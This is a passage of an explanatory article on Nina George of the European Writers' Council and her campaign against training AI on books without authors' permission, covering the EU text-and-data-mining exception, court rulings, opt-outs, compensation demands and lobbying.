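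The president answers to the assembly, chairs its meetings and those of the board, and has the casting vote when the board is tied. The Secretary General runs the EWC day to day and can represent it legally. As political commissioner, George prepares and argues the federation's policy. She holds neither of the other two posts and is no longer on the board. She leads the EWC's AI task force with Pfister Fetz, works on contracts and on payments for library loans, and is one of the federation's representatives at WIPO's copyright committee.

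Serrano, the Polish novelist Grażyna Plebanek and the Catalan writer Sebastià Portell have led the EWC since George stepped down as president, and she has remained political commissioner under all three. This gives the federation an experienced negotiator whose work continues across elections, but the member associations can replace her only indirectly, through the board they elect.

Her work includes explaining EU law to the members. In Oslo on 24 May 2025, she had ten minutes to introduce delegates to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and to the EWC's concerns about it. Later that afternoon, she and Bensimon moderated the reports from group discussions on how AI was affecting authors' work. The assembly adopted a resolution on AI the next day.

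In Brussels on 13 June 2026, George chaired a panel on how collecting societies could help protect authors' rights, a subject she knew from VG Wort. According to the European Writers' Council's *EWC AGM 2026* (2026), the speakers were Samantha Holman of the international federation IFRRO, Kurt Van Damme of the Belgian society Reprobel and Niina Vettensola of the Finnish society Sanasto. IFRRO and Reprobel also sponsored the weekend's events. Authors and collecting societies share many interests, but the EWC also has to question how the societies license and pay for authors' work, which is harder when they help fund its meetings.

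## Her case against training AI on books without permission

Companies train large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on collections of text that include millions of books. Training involves copying, and copying a book normally requires the author's permission. AI companies say the exception for text and data mining (TDM) in the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive lets them copy books without it. George says legislators never meant the exception for AI companies.

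### The exception for text and data mining

The Directive defines TDM as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data" in digital form to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. A historian might use it to trace a word through ten thousand novels. The computer has to copy the novels to analyse them, so the historian would infringe copyright without an exception or a licence.

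Article 3 allows research organisations, libraries and museums to copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and authors cannot object. Article 4 allows anyone, including a company, to copy lawfully accessible works for any kind of mining, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved this right (an "opt-out"). An opt-out should be machine-readable for works online and can be a printed notice in a physical book. Neither article requires anyone to pay the author.

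A company that wants to train a model on a novel must obtain a lawful copy and check for an opt-out. If it finds one, it needs a licence; otherwise it may copy the novel without asking. Whether the finished model may reproduce passages from the novel is a separate matter.

### What legislators intended

George told Matthaios Tsimitakis of the website Creatives Unite in *Stolen Words Are Stolen Futures* (2026) that the exception for text and data mining (TDM) came into EU law "without the intention of covering AI development". In a letter to members of the European Parliament, which George and seven colleagues signed, the European Writers' Council (2025) said it had warned them during the 2019 negotiations that technology companies would use the exception to build software that competed with authors. It said the politicians had replied that this was not the intention. The letter also cited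 legal studies by Nicola Lucchi and by Tim Dornis and Sebastian Stober, which distinguish AI development from TDM.

The warning also weakens her case, because it means legislators knew of the risk and still adopted a definition covering "any" analytical technique. The Directive's preamble mentions developing new technologies as one purpose of mining. In 2024 the EU's AI Act required developers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs under Article 4, which would make little sense if Article 4 had nothing to do with training. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, says the exception already covers training and opposes narrowing it.

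German courts have ruled differently on different kinds of copying. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit organisation that had copied one of his pictures to build a dataset for AI training. He lost in Hamburg in 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025, because the judges regarded the copying as text and data mining, which is covered by a copyright exception. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German collecting society for music, against OpenAI. It found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs and reproduced them in response to simple prompts. The court held that the exception covers copying for analysis, but not a lasting copy inside the model. The two rulings are compatible, and the Munich ruling helps authors whose text a model has memorised more than those whose books it has only analysed.

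The first case on generative AI to reach the EU Court of Justice is less encouraging for George. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news websites, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, the Court's adviser on the case, proposed an answer on 3 November 2026 in *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). He considers that the TDM exception generally permits training on protected works. He also rejects an argument on which the EWC relies heavily, based on the "three-step test" in international copyright law. Under this test, an exception must apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the rightsholder.

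Advocate General Szpunar's views do not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he also advised them not to answer the questions about training, since nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he called some of his views on such hypothetical matters provisional. If the Court follows his advice completely, it will leave those questions open. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (2026), Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues had urged the Court to be cautious.

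Szpunar was more sympathetic to publishers about chatbots' output. An answer may infringe their rights if it recognisably reuses an article's wording, to the point that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still use the facts. This part of the opinion concerns a right specific to press publishers, so a novelist could not invoke it directly.

### Whom the exception serves

George also objects to the exception on principle. In February 2025 she told *The Guardian* that it was "devastating", as quoted in the European Writers' Council's *EWC, ESCA, CEATL and EU MEPs slammed AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025). Earlier exceptions balanced authors' interests against the public's, for example by letting schools photocopy texts. Now, she said, "business interest will be served for the first time". She could not find out whether any company had used her own books.

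Her "for the first time" goes too far, because EU law has had an exception since 2001 for temporary technical copies, which internet companies need to run their networks. Her broader point is stronger. Unlike a school that photocopies a chapter, a company that trains a model on novels may go on to sell a service that writes competing ones. The public benefits if the models are useful, but George and the EWC think it has gained very little.

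Even research is less separate from business than Article 3 suggests. One complaint in the July 2025 letter was that companies form partnerships with research institutions and later use the collected works commercially, although authors could never opt out of the research. The EWC now wants the Commission to remove the TDM exceptions. If that included Article 3, the historian with ten thousand novels would need licences too. In its submission *Key Issues* (2026), Creative Commons, which publishes the free licences of that name, asks instead for a clearer and broader Article 3.

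### Opt-out or opt-in

"Our 'no' is ignored," George said in June 2026. Her complaint about opt-outs has the widest support of any part of her case. Creative Commons agrees that opt-outs have no common standard and that developers do not respect the existing tools. The European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the present systems as "often impractical". The usual tool, a file called robots.txt, lists the parts of a website that automated programs should avoid, but it does not accompany an e-book. The EWC says that Amazon offers self-publishers no machine-readable opt-out. A later opt-out also cannot remove a book from a model that a company has already trained.

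Communia, a network that campaigns for the public domain, defended the EU's arrangement in 2023 as a sensible balance between authors and those who want to analyse their works. Like Creative Commons, it would rather repair the opt-out than abolish it. One proposed repair is a central register. George and her colleagues rejected any register that authors must join to be protected, since authors' rights arise without formalities, but they were considering a voluntary directory at the EU's intellectual property office. The directory could identify each book by a code calculated from its text, which would still work after someone had removed the book's metadata.

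Several companies took books from pirate libraries such as Library Genesis. This is some of the worst conduct, and it has little to do with opt-outs. The exception requires lawful access, and the Parliament's report confirms that pirated copies do not qualify. A company prepared to use a pirate library would presumably ignore an opt-in rule as well. Authors need evidence and enforcement in these cases, so the EWC demands that developers list each book they use.

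Printed books are a harder case. The European Writers' Council's *Cultural and Creative Sectors in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how Anthropic bought books in bulk, cut off their spines, scanned them and destroyed them. It says Amazon is alleged to do the same with rare books from Europe. A company that buys a second-hand novel has a lawful copy, and a novel printed in 1995 contains no opt-out. But the scanning the Council describes happened in the United States, where EU copyright exceptions do not apply, so removing those exceptions would not by itself stop the practice.

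George would object even if every opt-out worked. She holds that "only 'yes' means yes", so an author who has never heard of TDM has not agreed to it by staying silent. But every copyright exception allows use without consent. A critic, for example, may quote a novel against its author's wishes. Her demand for a "yes" therefore depends on her earlier argument that AI training does not deserve an exception.

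Opt-in would also leave developers with far fewer books. In the letter of July 2025, the EWC reported that in its surveys over 50% of members insisted on the right to refuse any use, while about 15% were ready to license, only with full control and substantial payment. Small companies and universities would find it hardest to negotiate with thousands of authors, so the rule could strengthen the large American companies that George criticises. Voluntary licensing through collecting societies would reduce this problem, and the EWC accepts it in principle in the letter. It rejects compulsory licences, which would again take away authors' right to refuse.

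Bargaining power is a problem under either rule. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticises Szpunar for assuming that press publishers can bargain with Google, although no competition authority has found that they can. A single novelist has less bargaining power than a publisher, so the EWC also wants competition law changed to let authors' associations publicly advise their members on fees.

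### What she wants companies to pay for

George asks for payment for three kinds of harm. The first is the use of the books, including the time it took to write them. The second is the damage AI output does to the market: fake books, less visibility for real ones, and lost work for translators, editors and writers. The third is the cost to society. For example, a translator without commissions pays nothing into a pension scheme, and the state may have to support her later.

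For the first harm she suggested "60,000 per book as a minimum", without naming a currency. The EWC's submission of September 2026 gives the figure in euros, based on 1,000 hours of work per book at 60 euros an hour. This rate is generous because the submission derives it from a salary of 60,000 euros for a year of 1,000 to 1,700 hours. At 1,700 hours, the rate would be about 35 euros and the book would be worth about 35,000 euros.

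| Payment | Amount per book |
|---|---|
| George's minimum, in the EWC's currency | €60,000 |
| The same 1,000 hours, with a working year of 1,700 hours | about €35,000 |
| Highest usual German advance, by George's own account | €15,000 |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement, before legal fees | about $3,000 |

The last figure comes from the largest payment so far. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by three American authors on behalf of many others. The settlement covered roughly 480,000 books, and authors usually have to share the money with their publishers. George's minimum is about twenty times that last figure, even before converting euros to dollars.

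The two sums are for different things. The American judge, William Alsup, had ruled that training on books was fair use, a broad exception in US law, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic therefore paid for piracy, and the settlement gave it no licence for future training. The settlement also excluded books without a timely US copyright registration, which many European books lack. A closer comparison is HarperCollins' 2024 offer to pay some of its American authors $2,500 each for a three-year licence to an AI company.

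George bases her price of 60,000 euros per book on the author's labour, while a buyer would consider how much the book adds to the model. One novel among millions adds almost nothing, so a company could refuse any single author who asked for that much. It could not refuse them all, which gives authors a much stronger claim as a group than each has alone. But at George's rate, a million books would cost a single developer 60 billion euros. Her demand makes more sense as an opening position or a refusal than as a price at which many licences would be sold.

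The other two harms are harder to measure. The EWC says that commissions for translators in the five larger book markets fell by a third over five years, and those for illustrators by a quarter. These figures closely resemble those from a 2024 British survey by the Society of Authors, in which 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators said they had lost work to AI. If that survey is the source, the EWC has presented the share of people who lost work as the share of commissions lost. It also writes that "it is thought" that machines generate half of all new e-books. Its demand for an EU-wide study of market harm is sensible, because the present numbers would not support a claim for damages.

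Her case also faces a legal difficulty, because copyright protects authors against copying but not against competition from new texts in the same genre. Compensating authors for lost markets, and especially for unpaid pension contributions, would probably require a new levy or tax.

### "The Future of Creativity"

In January 2026 George made a broader case in *The Future of Creativity*, an essay for the *Green European Journal*. She argued that authors' rights are about freedom, because they let people speak in their own voice and make them responsible for what they say, and that people who leave their writing to a machine give up both. She cited a Max Planck Institute study of more than 770,000 podcasts and videos, which concluded that people were starting to talk like ChatGPT. She feared that this loss of variety would make opinions easier to manipulate.

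Several of the essay's statements about the technology are wrong. George wrote that present AI "can only focus on a single task", and that a chatbot could either drive straight ahead or recognise a red light. Yet in the same essay she listed homework, job applications, translations, love letters and advice among the things people used ChatGPT for. By 2026 a single model could also interpret pictures, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

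She also wrote that chatbots follow a growing list of prohibited terms, which in June she put at "300, 400, or even more words". As a result, she said, they could never be sarcastic, ironic or mean. Developers do restrict what their models say, and the public has little control over those decisions. But the restrictions come mainly from training and from separate filters that respond to meaning, and chatbots readily write sarcasm on request. Her number may come from a list of about 400 English words that Google used in 2019 to exclude web pages from a training dataset. The list was not used to restrict a model's output.

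According to the essay, OpenAI built GPT-3 on 45 terabytes of text and "also seven million copyrighted books". OpenAI reported 45 terabytes of web text before filtering and about 0.6 terabytes after. The seven million books match the size of Library Genesis, which lawsuits have linked to Meta's models, among others. Authors have a strong complaint about pirated books even without mixing two companies' data in this way.

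In June she said that AI "is just reproducing what already exists". Models do memorise some texts, as the Munich court found, but they also produce new results. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a faster way of multiplying certain tables of numbers than any known since 1969, and by late 2026 AI systems had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. These results do not show that AI can write good novels. But her economic argument does not depend on the claim, and may be stronger without it. If AI output were only copied, existing law would already forbid much of it, so the greater threat to authors is AI-generated books that are new enough to be legal.

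George trusts readers to notice the difference between AI and human writing. In June she said that AI "is not good enough for a long journey of 300 or 400 pages". Leading models can now take in the text of several novels at once, so length alone is no longer an obstacle, but quality over a whole book is less certain. In a 2025 study by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon, trained writers preferred AI passages to those of human experts once a model had been tuned on a particular author's books, but the passages were at most 450 words long. Her confidence is hard to reconcile with the EWC's September submission, which says that machine-made books deceive buyers and at peak times take 80 of the top 100 places on a Kindle bestseller list. Fake clicks and reviews explain part of that, so the rankings don't show that readers enjoyed or even finished the books.

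### The campaign to change the law

The European Parliament took up the subject in a report by the German conservative Axel Voss. His first draft, in 2025, proposed a new exception for generative AI with an opt-out. George and her colleagues opposed the exception in their letter. The legal affairs committee's final report, dated 25 February 2026, contains no such exception. Parliament adopted the resolution on 10 March by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to the European Writers' Council's *When ART rules* (2026). ART stands for authorisation, remuneration and transparency.

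The committee's text includes much of what the EWC wants. Developers should list protected works individually, and if they don't, courts should presume that they used the works. EU copyright law should apply to every model on the EU market, wherever a company trained it. The Commission should look for a way to pay for past uses, though not through a flat fee for a global licence. But the committee does not ask the Commission to replace opt-out with opt-in for books. It calls the law ambiguous, asks for clarification and proposes a better tool for excluding works from training. The resolution is also not binding, since only the Commission can propose a change to the Directive.

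The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, went further on 23 April. According to the European Writers' Council's *Council of Europe says "Yes to Authors' Rights"* (2026), the Assembly's resolution, which is also non-binding, called on member states to clarify that the TDM exceptions do not apply to AI training. George praised the organisation as "firmly committed to copyright, authors, and artists".

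The Commission, which has the power to act, began reviewing the Directive in 2026. In its reply to the first consultation, the European Writers' Council (EWC) called for the exceptions to be removed and not replaced with a new exception or compulsory licences. In September it denounced the shredding of scanned books. On 12 October it criticised a draft report by Parliament's culture committee as too timid and declared that AI was "not a tool" but a threat to authors' profession. Four days later it proposed a label for AI products modelled on the Nutri-Score, the coloured scale on European food packaging. In November the Irish Writers Union and the EWC warned about AI as a committee of the Irish parliament heard evidence on copyright, according to Writing.ie's *Irish Authors Demand Urgent AI Regulation* (2026).
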